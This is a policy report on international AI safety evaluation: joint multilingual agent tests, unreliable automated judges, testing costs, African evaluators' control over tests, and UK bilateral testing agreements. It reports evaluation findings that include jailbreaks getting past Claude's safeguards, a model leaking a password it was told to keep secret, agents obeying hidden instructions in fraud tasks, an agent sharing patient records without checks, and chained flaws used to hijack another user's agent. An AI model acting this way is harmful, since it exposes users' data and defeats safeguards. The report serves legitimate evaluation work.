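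Institutes then translated the task into eight other languages, usually by machine first, and native speakers checked the result. They couldn't always translate word for word. In the Hindi version, Singapore replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money, which are more familiar in India. The new names had to appear in both the task and the tool, or the tool might fail. In the Farsi version, Canada left the names of tools in English, as Farsi-speaking programmers normally do, but translated much of the text inside them. The mixture was tiring to check because Farsi runs from right to left and code runs from left to right.

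These local changes make a task more realistic but less uniform. If an agent refuses the M-Pesa fraud in Kiswahili and commits the Airtel Money fraud in Hindi, the cause could be the language or the company. The February exercise had shown that a faithful translation can also cause problems. One copyright prompt involved T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute marked the answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the supposed violation was legal.

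Singapore ran the task in Moonshot with two agents in nine languages, producing 18 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, tool use and final answers. Two other language models then each judged every transcript, producing 36 automated verdicts.

Finally, people read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had passed and whether it had answered in the right language, written clearly, made anything up or contradicted itself. Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the reviewers' main marking sheet to avoid influencing them. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's marks for the English versions.

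| Stage | Done once for everyone | Repeated in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Task, simulated tools and pass criteria | Local names and services, where needed |
| Translation | Agreement on which parts to translate | Translation and a native speaker's check |
| Running | Software and settings | One run for each model |
| Automated scoring | Instructions for the judges | Translated instructions and four verdicts |
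| Human checking | Marking guide and calculator for the scores | Reading and marking two transcripts |

The 156 tasks produced 312 transcripts per language. Assuming a person needs ten minutes to mark each transcript, each language takes 52 hours. A third model would add 26 hours per language. This is modest compared with the work of writing new tests, but the Network can't reduce it by adding members who each bring a new language.

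Countries with a common language could share this work too. Kiswahili is an official language in Tanzania and Uganda as well as Kenya, and French is official in 27 countries. A group of French-speaking countries could pay for translation and human marking once, then check only the tasks that depend on local laws or companies.

### How far settings and software changed the results

Two institutes can run the same test on the same model and get different results. For the February exercise, the institutes ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the runs consistent enough to report only one. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests, using the same settings on slightly different computer systems.

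In Japan's own run, 63.7% of the Japanese jailbreaks succeeded against the weaker model, so it resisted about 36%. In the main results, around 50% of answers were acceptable for at least one model. Japan scored its own run automatically, while humans scored the main results, so the difference of about 14 points can't show how much the computer systems mattered. Japan also found that one model gave acceptable answers to 91.7% of one dataset's 48 prompts in Japanese and 89.6% in English, a difference of one answer.

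In the July report, Model A's English pass rate is 57% in Canada's section and 60% in France's, although both figures come from the same set of transcripts. That gap is about as large as some of the gaps between languages.

The July exercise tested the effect of settings more thoroughly, including temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. South Korea tried 11 temperatures on Model A's fraud and leak tasks, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in safety. On the cyber tasks, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average Intercode score by 39%. Model F changed little, perhaps because its other settings already limited its choice of words. In their closing summaries, Seah and colleagues and UK AISI swap the two models and say that Model F got worse, which contradicts the detailed analysis.

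Prompts had smaller effects. When the testers tried two new prompts for how Model F should reason, its score on Intercode fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one and hardly changed with the other. Across all the cyber tests, the statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing one of the agent's tools.

Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also produced almost no extra successes. But less than a year later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones when it reached a limit of 100 million. Seah and colleagues had warned that more capable models might need higher limits, and they advised evaluators to find the right limit for each new test instead of copying theirs.

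Faults in the test itself could matter more than any of these settings. The testers found signs of a fault in the test computer, such as a missing file or an unresponsive service, in the transcripts of 13% of Model E's failed cyber attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task that required the agent to fetch a file from the internet. The test computer could not reach the file, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four failures out of ten.

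A better model might have found a way around some of these faults. But a fault in a shared test affects every institute that uses it. If ten countries had run the task with the wrong file name, they would have got similar results and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Someone has to read the transcripts of failed attempts, even when a trusted partner provides the test for free.

### How often automated judges disagreed with people

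Language models are much cheaper markers than people, and reliable ones would let institutes avoid most of the human work that they now repeat in each language. The joint tests suggest that the models available in 2025 were not reliable enough.

In the February exercise, the judge and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%, Mandarin at 10.6%, Farsi at 8.9%, French at 8.3% and Korean at 6.7%. The rate also depended on what they were judging. France's institute reported that they disagreed 3% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. For two of the three datasets, they disagreed about 8% of the time on whether the model had refused.

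The judge often passed answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful advice. In one French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model declined to reveal the password but leaked it by adding a reminder that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge still marked the secret as safe.

A low rate of disagreement between human and automated marks can hide a serious weakness, because most answers are harmless and easy to mark. Japan's institute compared the two sets of marks for 400 answers from each model, on a test without jailbreaks.

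| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, answers the judge also rejected | 41 | 11 |
| Of those, answers the judge accepted | 40 | 19 |
| Disagreement across all 400 answers | 10% | 5% |

The judge missed about half of the first model's harmful answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. An institute that relied on it would have reported that 10% of the first model's answers were unacceptable, when people put the figure at 20%. In this sample, the judge never rejected an answer that people accepted, so only its approvals needed a human check.

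Agents were harder to judge than chat. In the July exercise, one automated judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, with an average of about 23%. The other disagreed on 23% to 41%, with an average of about 28%. Both tended to be too lenient, except in Mandarin, where they were stricter than people. Sometimes an agent began a crime and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for having started, while the automated judges sometimes passed it because it hadn't finished.

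Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Countries whose languages have little text online may therefore need human markers most, and they often have less money to pay them. Judges have probably improved since 2025, as other language models have. But to find out whether a new judge works in Kiswahili, an institute still has to compare a sample of its verdicts with those of Kiswahili speakers.

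### What Inspect and Moonshot save a new institute

An evaluator can use either Inspect or Moonshot to send test questions to a model, handle errors, and record and score the answers. Both include many public benchmarks. Without them, a new institute would have to write and debug its own system before running its first test. If that took two engineers a year, at the £150,000 per person assumed earlier, the free software would save £300,000.

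The software also makes it easier to repeat someone else's work. Singapore put the datasets and scoring methods from the February exercise into Moonshot, where anyone can use them. For the July cyber tests, the UK suggested code that would convert the output of different models into a common format in Inspect. The testers also used a version of Cybench that the US CAISI had published, even though the United States took no part in that exercise. Published software remains available when a partner leaves, but that partner's staff, secret information and access to models may not.

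Even with free software, the institute has to pay to use the models. The standard cyber test in July had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the £10 per million tokens assumed earlier, the maximum of almost 3 billion tokens would cost nearly £30,000 for each model. Most attempts stopped well before the limit, so the real cost was lower. But a poor set-up can be expensive. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, Model E used an extra 604 million tokens on Intercode, worth about £6,000 at the same price.

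The public benchmarks that come with the software are the most likely to have appeared in models' training data, so an institute that wants to avoid inflated scores has to write its own questions and keep them private. It also needs people who can choose suitable tests, recognise broken ones and mark answers in local languages.

Neither program gives an institute a secure facility, secret information about attackers or early access to a closed model. A new institute with the computers to run an open-weight model could use Inspect to test it within days of its release.

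### The best-practice rules of July 2026

The Network turned some of these lessons into common rules in its first best-practice document, released in July 2026 when members met in Seoul alongside a machine learning conference. NAAIMES wrote it for third-party evaluators, including private firms, who want to run existing automated tests on AI models. It draws heavily on draft guidance from NIST, of which CAISI is a part.

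Evaluators should decide why they are running a test and define exactly what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. They should read some of the benchmark's questions themselves and check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between the models.

Evaluators must score every model the same way, but they may have to adjust the prompt and settings for each one to find the most it can do. They should keep the prompt the same when comparing how models respond to that particular prompt.

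NAAIMES recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, 70% to 80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% to produce the final score. These percentages are only a starting point, because the number of questions in each set matters more.

If Singapore had followed this rule in the July exercise and kept a quarter of the 156 tasks for the final score, it would have had 39. A pass rate near 50% would then have had a confidence interval of about plus or minus 16 percentage points, twice as wide as with the full set. An institute needs many more tasks to follow the rule without losing precision. Writing them is a fixed cost, so better methods that require more tasks strengthen the case for sharing it.

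Under other rules, evaluators should block internet access unless the task needs it, so that the model can't look up the answers. They should run several trials of each question and report how uncertain the result is. They should also compare their early results with published scores, because the company or computer running a model can accidentally weaken it. For every run, they should keep the full transcripts and record the model version, the software, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, so that another institute could repeat the test or find out why its own result differs.

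The document does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also leaves out red-teaming, expert assessments and studies of how much an AI system helps a person carry out a task. These are among the most expensive parts of a national institute's work. It mostly excludes agents too, although the Network's largest joint test was of agents. NAAIMES refers readers to other guidance on agents, and AISI expects them to be a particular focus of the members' next shared advice.

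NAAIMES acknowledges that evaluators with few resources may not be able to follow every recommendation, but it gives them little help in deciding what to leave out and treats which ones to prioritize as an open question. Two institutes that follow the recommendations should find it easier to compare results, but these are only advice, so neither institute has to accept the other's results.

### The new name and the British coordinating role

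The new name, adopted in December 2025, drops the word "safety". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluation. As coordinator for 2026, the UK took on the task of turning the members' discussions into more detailed guidance.

The members published a first list of eight points of agreement in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should set clear aims, use methods that others can repeat, report each test separately, explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be or whether every test should start with risk modelling.

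The US government has presented its part in this work as serving the national interest. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. CAISI founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting. The February list reflected many of CAISI's existing projects, including the draft guidance that the July document later drew on. The United States thus strongly influenced the common methods, even though it had stayed out of the last joint test.

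The Network does not seem to have run a fourth joint test. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the one in July 2025. They also found that the lead institutes ran the models in all three tests, so a member could take part without running a model itself. Since the Network changed its name, its main publications have been guidance and papers on methods. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on their own.

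## Kenya's part in the joint tests and what African evaluators control

Kenya took part in both joint tests of 2025. Its staff marked answers in Kiswahili and later wrote tasks, but no published record shows them running a model, so it is unclear whether taking part left Kenya able to carry out its own evaluation. Adan and colleagues examined this question for Kenya, the Network's other members and a group of African research projects. They argue that shared evaluation can give a country more work without more control, and call the difference a "control gap".

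### Who designs a test and who runs it

Their framework has four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over an evaluation has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, which method to use and how to score the results, and infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test runs on. Design authority can be partial. One country might add tasks or languages to a test while another decides what counts as harm and which automated judge to use.

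Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets its resources, including how long it can use them, whether it can renew them, and whether it runs the model itself or only sees answers that someone else collected. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place where its results are meant to be used. A Kenyan mobile payment company, for example, would learn little from a rigorous test of fraud on American bank accounts.

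An evaluator is independent if it can choose what to test, repeat the test, publish the findings and continue testing when new models appear, all without approval from a company or another institute. Being named as an author doesn't count towards independence.

Adan and colleagues combine the two parts of power into four types of arrangement. In "extractive collaboration", an evaluator contributes labour, data or a few tasks to a test that others design and run. In "dependent innovation", it designs the test but relies on someone else's infrastructure. In "constrained independence", it designs the test and controls at least part of the infrastructure, but lacks the money to do much more. In "execution without design", it runs a test that others designed.

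### From marking answers to writing tasks

In the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the tests and Kenya's institute marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Its reviewers caught errors that someone who didn't speak the language would have missed. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated judge recorded that the model had not refused. In another case, a model gave some of the steps for an illegal act before explaining that it was illegal. According to Vij and colleagues, the models also sometimes answered Kiswahili questions in English, repeated the question or answered a different one.

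Adan and colleagues rated Kenya's independence in this exercise as "none" because Kenya had not chosen the models, set the measures or repeated the test. The rating seems slightly harsh. The published results used the human reviewer's mark wherever it differed from the automated judge's, so Kenyan reviewers decided the Kiswahili scores within Singapore's marking guide. Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the test, but Kenya hardly needs one, since the questions and scoring methods are public in Moonshot and both models are open-weight.

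Kenya had a larger role in July. It wrote ten of the 156 fraud and leak tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes adapted the rest from public benchmarks. Kenya also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the cyber tests. The same four Kenyan staff co-authored both reports, so they could use in July what they had learned in February.

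The weaker agent did not outright refuse any of the 29 openly harmful requests for private information. It also failed all 13 fraud tasks that contained a hidden instruction, while the stronger agent passed them all. But the stronger agent sometimes gathered patient records and shared them for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. The automated judges disagreed with the Kenyan reviewers about 40% of the time. In its part of Seah and colleagues' report, Kenya's institute recommended investing in reviewers fluent in Swahili and adjusting the automated judges for Swahili.

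Even so, Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the automated judges. Adan and colleagues rated Kenya's independence as "minimal" and compared its position with what they think a joint test should offer every member:

| What each member should have | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Leadership of at least one type of harm, including its scoring | Partly: it wrote tasks but didn't lead or set the scoring |
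| Direct access to models and computing | No: the tasks ran on Singapore's platform |
| Written access terms lasting several years | Not shown in public documents |
| Tasks that reflect local risks, and judges checked in each language | Partly: local tasks, but unreliable judges in Kiswahili |
| Freedom to publish separately and reuse the tests | Partly: co-authorship, but no documented right to reuse |

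### Canada, Australia and the other members

If a lack of money explained Kenya's position, the richer members should all have run models. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in each of the three exercises. The United States missed the last one, which leaves 29 records. Seven of these are nearly empty because the report on the pilot names only its three leads. Of the 22 documented roles, eight were lead roles, and all eight included running models. Only five of the other 14 did.

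| Institute | February 2025 | July 2025 | Documented model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Marked and analysed Kiswahili | Wrote ten tasks, marked Kiswahili, helped analyse cyber tests | Neither |
| Canada | Checked translations, marked Cantonese and Farsi | Translated and marked Farsi, helped analyse cyber tests | Neither |
| Australia | Repeated the Mandarin test | Ran cyber tests, proposed extra measures, marked Mandarin | Both |
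| Japan | Co-led the language part, repeated the Japanese test | Translated and marked Japanese | February only |
| EU AI Office | Joined the discussions | Ran cyber tests that others had designed | July only |

Canada is a rich country, yet its institute had a role close to Kenya's and, on paper, even less influence over the design, since it added no tasks of its own. Low national income therefore can't fully explain why a member has no documented runs. Australia's record also shows that an institute can run models in an exercise without leading it.

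Roles changed between the two exercises. In February, Australia was the only non-lead with documented runs. In July, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office also ran models. Japan ran its own test in February but has no documented run in July. It presumably hadn't lost the ability in five months, so a missing run in one exercise is weak evidence that an institute couldn't do one. These records contain no earlier run by Kenya or Canada, so they don't show whether either could have run models in July.

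### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also looked for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They examined 47 of more than 200 sources in detail and kept 12 projects, including Kenya's part in the two joint tests. Three researchers classified every project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

| Project | What it did | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African evaluators |
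|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test, February 2025 | Tested chat models in Kiswahili | Others | Others | None |
| Joint test, July 2025 | Tested AI agents in Kiswahili | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google Research | Tested medical models' knowledge of African herbal remedies | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| University of Barcelona | Tested an ultrasound model on African patients | Others | Others | Not assessed |
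| Uhura | Tested science knowledge and truthfulness in six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| AfroBench | Tested models in 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Tested models in 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| Qhala | Criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark | African team | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in universities | African team | None used | Of the analysis only |
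| Lelapa AI | Built and tested a small language model | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Tested how much data speech recognition needs | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Tested models' reading of emotion in tweets | African team | African team | High |

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, achieved high independence with very little computing. It trained speech recognition models in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, tested them on 6,910 recordings and released the models openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end chips, which would cost £60 at an assumed rental price of £3 an hour. The staff and the recordings must have cost far more. Sunbird could publish what it liked, but further work depends on a new grant.

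The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, had no dedicated funding. It collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, asked native speakers to volunteer to help label them, and adapted existing models using university computers and paid cloud services. It then released the collection publicly. Relying on volunteers limits how much the project can grow.

These two projects show that a local team can control a useful evaluation for a modest sum. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because both teams worked with models they could train or adapt themselves. No outside evaluator fully controls the infrastructure for testing a closed model, so even the UK's AISI depended on Anthropic when it tested Mythos Preview.

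AfroBench and IrokoBench had more ambitious subjects and less secure resources. Both came from Masakhane, an African community of language researchers. AfroBench combined 22 datasets covering 15 types of task and ran on credits from Google and OpenAI. Its team also made a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. For IrokoBench, people translated three sets of questions into African languages. The team relied on five separate sources of support:

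- a grant from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets
- computing credits from Oracle
- OpenAI's access programme for researchers
- an academic programme from Google
- a grant from Cohere For AI

Each source had its own application and time limit. None of the access programmes in the study renews automatically, and the commercial ones do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A team that loses one source may be unable to test the next model, even though it still has the questions. Credits from a developer also give a team that plans to reapply a reason to hold back bad results about that developer's model.

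In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. The Spanish team designed the method and did the analysis. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, which its African partners hardly lacked, so better computing would not have solved every problem.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

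Of the eight projects in which Africans ran or took part in a test, two had high independence, four partial, one minimal and one none. Teams with authority over a test's design but not its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this result. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without infrastructure will score lower. Eight cases are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

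They also classify infrastructure inconsistently. They say they treat credits from a provider as partial control, and they did so for Lelapa AI, which used free credits from Microsoft. But they classified AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also used credits, as having external infrastructure. Lelapa's venture funding gives it some protection if Microsoft withdraws, which may explain the difference. If AfroBench and IrokoBench had also been rated as having partial control, they would have moved from "dependent innovation" to "constrained independence". Both projects would still have been only partly independent, so the main finding would still hold.

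The study relies on public documents, and reports on joint tests may describe the leads' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya may therefore have run models without the reports mentioning it. Adan and colleagues spoke informally with people from several projects to check their reading, but did not use those conversations as evidence. They plan interviews, which could establish whether Kenya and Canada chose not to run models or were unable to, since the documents leave this unclear.

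### The case for specialising

Kenya may not need to run models. Singapore can send a Kiswahili question to a model as easily as Kenya can, but Kenyan reviewers are better at judging the answer and know which frauds are common in Nairobi. If each country does what it is best at, the Network gets better tests for the same money. In July, the institutes similarly split the analysis of the cyber tests, which Seah and colleagues say was "for efficient division of resources".

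This argument is convincing for the most expensive tests. If Kenya repeated AISI's cyber range tests, it would need a secure facility and would learn little that AISI hadn't already published. If it wrote ten good tasks about mobile payments instead, it would add something no other member is likely to produce.

The argument is weaker for tests in Kiswahili, because running them is the cheap part. Gemma 2, one of the two models in the February exercise, has 27 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. If each of the 699 answers were 500 tokens long and the chip produced 25 tokens a second, the whole test would take about four hours and cost £12 at the rental price assumed above. The July tasks would cost more, since agents use more tokens. Assuming 20,000 tokens for each of the 156 tasks and £10 per million tokens, testing one model would cost about £31. Kenya would also need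 an engineer or two who could use Moonshot or Inspect, but it already has the people who mark the answers, and marking takes much longer than running the tests.

Leaving the runs to Singapore therefore saves Kenya little money and makes it wait for others. If criminals started using a new AI model to impersonate a mobile payment company, Kenya's staff could write a test within days, but they would then have to persuade Singapore to run it or wait for the next joint exercise. The last published exercise took place in July 2025.

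Specialising gives a country influence only if its partners would struggle without its contribution. Language skills alone may not give Kenya much influence. Canada handled Farsi and Cantonese in the joint tests, and the Network tested Hindi and Telugu without an Indian member. In the 2024 pilot, the United States ran a test that included Swahili and Yoruba, with no documented African role in the analysis. A rich country can often find speakers among its own residents, but knowledge of local frauds, laws and public services is harder to replace.

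Kenya could sensibly specialise in writing tasks and checking answers, while keeping enough staff and computing to run its own tests on available models. Adan and colleagues go further, recommending that every member lead part of each joint test and have its own access to models. They also want governments and international bodies to give African institutions multi-year funding. They report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record of dedicated computing.

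### New agreements and plans

Kenya has since looked for partners outside the joint tests, and on 22 September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic that includes cooperation on AI safety and evaluation. The declaration refers to the need for more African capacity to evaluate advanced AI but sets out no specific projects, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). iAfrica's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kenya and Anthropic announced no funding, computing, tools or timetable.

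Anthropic has information that Kenya's evaluators lack. iAfrica reports that shortly before the signing, Anthropic revealed that someone in Kenya had used its Claude model to write political posts ahead of the 2027 election, in batches of 50 and with instructions to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and judged that the posts had not reached real users. Kenya could use a case like this to design a local test, but it had to learn about the case from Anthropic.

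Kenya is also working with Australia, the UK and other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety, with a focus on children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Australia and the UK both have institutes that ran models in the joint tests, so they could offer Kenya training or shared computing, though the published plans don't mention either.

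*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a well-funded African institute that would do research, test AI systems and train staff for the whole continent. Countries could then share the cost of computing and engineers, while staff in each country wrote local tasks and marked answers in their own languages.

On a smaller scale, Eswatini launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the centre is a partnership between the Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa, and that AICE Africa will provide technical skills and training. The centre plans to train auditors, regulators and standards officers from across Africa, publish a baseline report on African AI standards and hold a summit in Mbabane in July 2027. It will draw on ISO 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but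 does not measure what a model can do.

The centre's testing laboratory is still a proposal. The partners want it to develop shared methods and benchmarks suited to African conditions, which would give it design authority. Whether it also gains infrastructure authority will depend on who pays for its computing and for how long, and on which models it can access. The Standard's report gives no budget or opening date for the laboratory, and the centre has not yet published any test results.

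## Bilateral agreements between national institutes

The UK's AISI also works with other countries individually. Between April 2024 and November 2026, the UK agreed or renewed partnerships on AI testing with the United States, Australia, Canada and Norway. Two governments can work together without waiting for the rest of the Network, and can share information that neither would share with a group of ten. But the UK's written agreements with its partners mostly state intentions, and only the American partnership has led to published joint tests.

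### What the UK and its partners promised

The agreement between the UK and US institutes came first, on 1 April 2024, five months after both countries announced their institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes "intend to" develop a shared approach to evaluation, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and share information across all their activities. They would only "explore" personnel exchanges, although the headline of the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented these as part of the deal. Staff exchanges were still an aim 17 months later, in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025).

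Australia signed a memorandum with the UK on 25 May 2026, while it was still setting up its institute. The two countries aim to share good testing practice and information about new models' capabilities, and to do research together. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement will "open the door" to staff exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention them.

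The UK's partnership with Canada began with the firmest promises. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) says that AISI "will share" its priority access to a public British computing facility for joint research, and that the two countries will put measures in place for secondments. They renewed the partnership in October 2026. The new text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished, promises regular exchanges on models' abilities, risks and test methods. It also promises better information-sharing, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the governments are now only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which is a weaker promise on secondments than the one they made in 2024.

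Norway's agreement is the most cautious. On 12 November 2026, ministers "committed to explore" several kinds of cooperation, including sharing good testing practice between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* creates no legal obligations and makes all cooperation subject to available resources. Even so, it gives Norway a link to AISI that it doesn't get through the Network, since it is not a member.

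| | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2026 | Canada, 2026 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Intend to develop a shared approach | Aim to share and research | Will hold regular exchanges | Will explore sharing |
| Findings | Intend to share, subject to laws and contracts | Aim to share | Will hold regular exchanges | Will explore sharing general knowledge |
| Staff exchanges | Will explore | Possible later | Will explore | Not mentioned |
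| Coordinated tests | Intend to do at least one | Not mentioned | Will explore | Not mentioned |
| Channel for secrets | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Five Eyes | Cyber agencies take part, but only to share good practice |

The published British texts do not set out how a partner can leave, and only the one with Norway mentions resources. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), a similar agreement between two of the UK's partners, is more specific. Each country pays its own costs, and neither has to spend anything extra. They must name contact points within 30 days and write a workplan within 180. Either can leave with six months' notice, and neither can take a dispute to court. An institute that relied on the other's tests would therefore have six months to replace them, much less time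 than it would need to build a secure facility and hire a team.

Evidence of work done under these agreements is uneven. Canada's institute committed C$1 million to AISI's Alignment Project, about 3% of the C$29 million that all the project's partners had pledged, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. That money pays for research into making AI systems reliable, not for joint evaluations. The agreements with Australia and Norway are too new for a lack of published results to mean much.

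### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The British and American institutes began by sharing results. In mid-2024, AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its findings to its American counterpart, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Later that year, both institutes tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. This went further than the April agreement, which had promised only a test of an already public model.

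The US and UK AI Safety Institutes both tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on biology, cyber-attacks and software development, without dividing these subjects between them. For Claude, they also tested the safeguards against harmful requests. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests", but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) more accurately calls this parallel testing. The US institute relied largely on public tests, while the UK institute added private ones. For o1, experts from the National Security Agency and three other US agencies helped the US institute, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

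The table gives the published scores, each beside that of the best older model in the same round.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: easier tasks from a set of 47 cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
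| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The two institutes got opposite results when they tested o1 on cyber-attacks. It scored ten percentage points above the best older model in the American test and ten points below it in the British one. The American lead was only four tasks out of 40, and three of the tasks o1 solved were cryptography problems that no other model had completed. A government that saw only one institute's result might have concluded that o1 was a clear advance in hacking, or a step back, depending on which result it saw. Together, the institutes concluded that o1 was roughly level with older models except in cryptography.

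The scores also seem to have changed between the two rounds. The older models in the o1 round were the same four that the institutes had tested for the Claude round, including the upgraded Claude. Their best score on the British cyber tasks rose from 36% to 46%, while their best score on the American test of improving other AI models fell from 57% to 49%. The descriptions of the tests did not change, so the cause may have been different settings, small changes to the tasks or chance. These shifts are about as large as most of the gaps between models.

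Both institutes could usually get past Claude's safeguards, the American one with public jailbreaks and the British one with both public and private ones. The American institute published its biology findings, but the British institute withheld its own for both models, so other countries could not compare the results in the area where a mistake might be most dangerous.

This arrangement saved little money, because each institute ran its own tests and paid its own staff. Its main benefit was a second opinion from people who had used different tasks. A small country that wants to test models more cheaply would need a partner willing to test on its behalf.

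In 2025 the institutes focused more on finding and fixing specific weaknesses. AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent ran from May to August, according to CyberScoop. In separate work on the agent's security, researchers combined several flaws to take over another user's agent about half the time. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI completed its work with both developers in partnership with AISI. This time the developers described the improvements in their own blog posts, and other institutes had no table of scores to check.

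The two institutes continued their partnership in July 2026 by testing Kimi K3, which was already public. They do not appear to have published a third joint report on an unreleased model. In October, a British minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In September, Washington had asked to test new models before Britain did.

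### What institutes can safely share

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two institutes to decide what to tell the rest of the Network. An institute asks whether the information includes a company's sensitive secrets, and whether a leak could threaten national security or help someone build more capable AI. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, it does not share with the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case.

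General methods are the easiest to share. Thurnherr puts evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, and lessons about running an institute in the safest group. Sharing them lets other countries start useful work sooner and reduces conflicting demands on developers. The main risks are that everyone copies the same mistake and that an institute finds it hard to change a plan after others have adopted it. Detailed methods are riskier to share because instructions for drawing a dangerous ability out of a model help criminals in much the same way as they help honest evaluators.

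Thurnherr treats test items as part of these detailed methods. Sharing finished tasks would save a new institute much of the cost of writing its own. But if the tasks leaked, developers could train on them, and questions about growing a virus may themselves be hazardous. AISI kept 32 of its 47 cyber tasks private in the 2024 tests. An institute can instead run such tasks for its partner and share only the scores, but the partner then has to trust the scoring.

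Timing matters most in deciding whether to share evaluation results. Thurnherr would not share them with the whole Network before a model's release. Early results would give other governments time to prepare, but if they leaked, competitors could learn what the model can do and criminals could learn which abilities to look for. After release the danger falls, and the decision depends on how detailed the results are. Thurnherr makes an exception for trusted allies, and AISI's exchange with the Americans in mid-2024 fits it.

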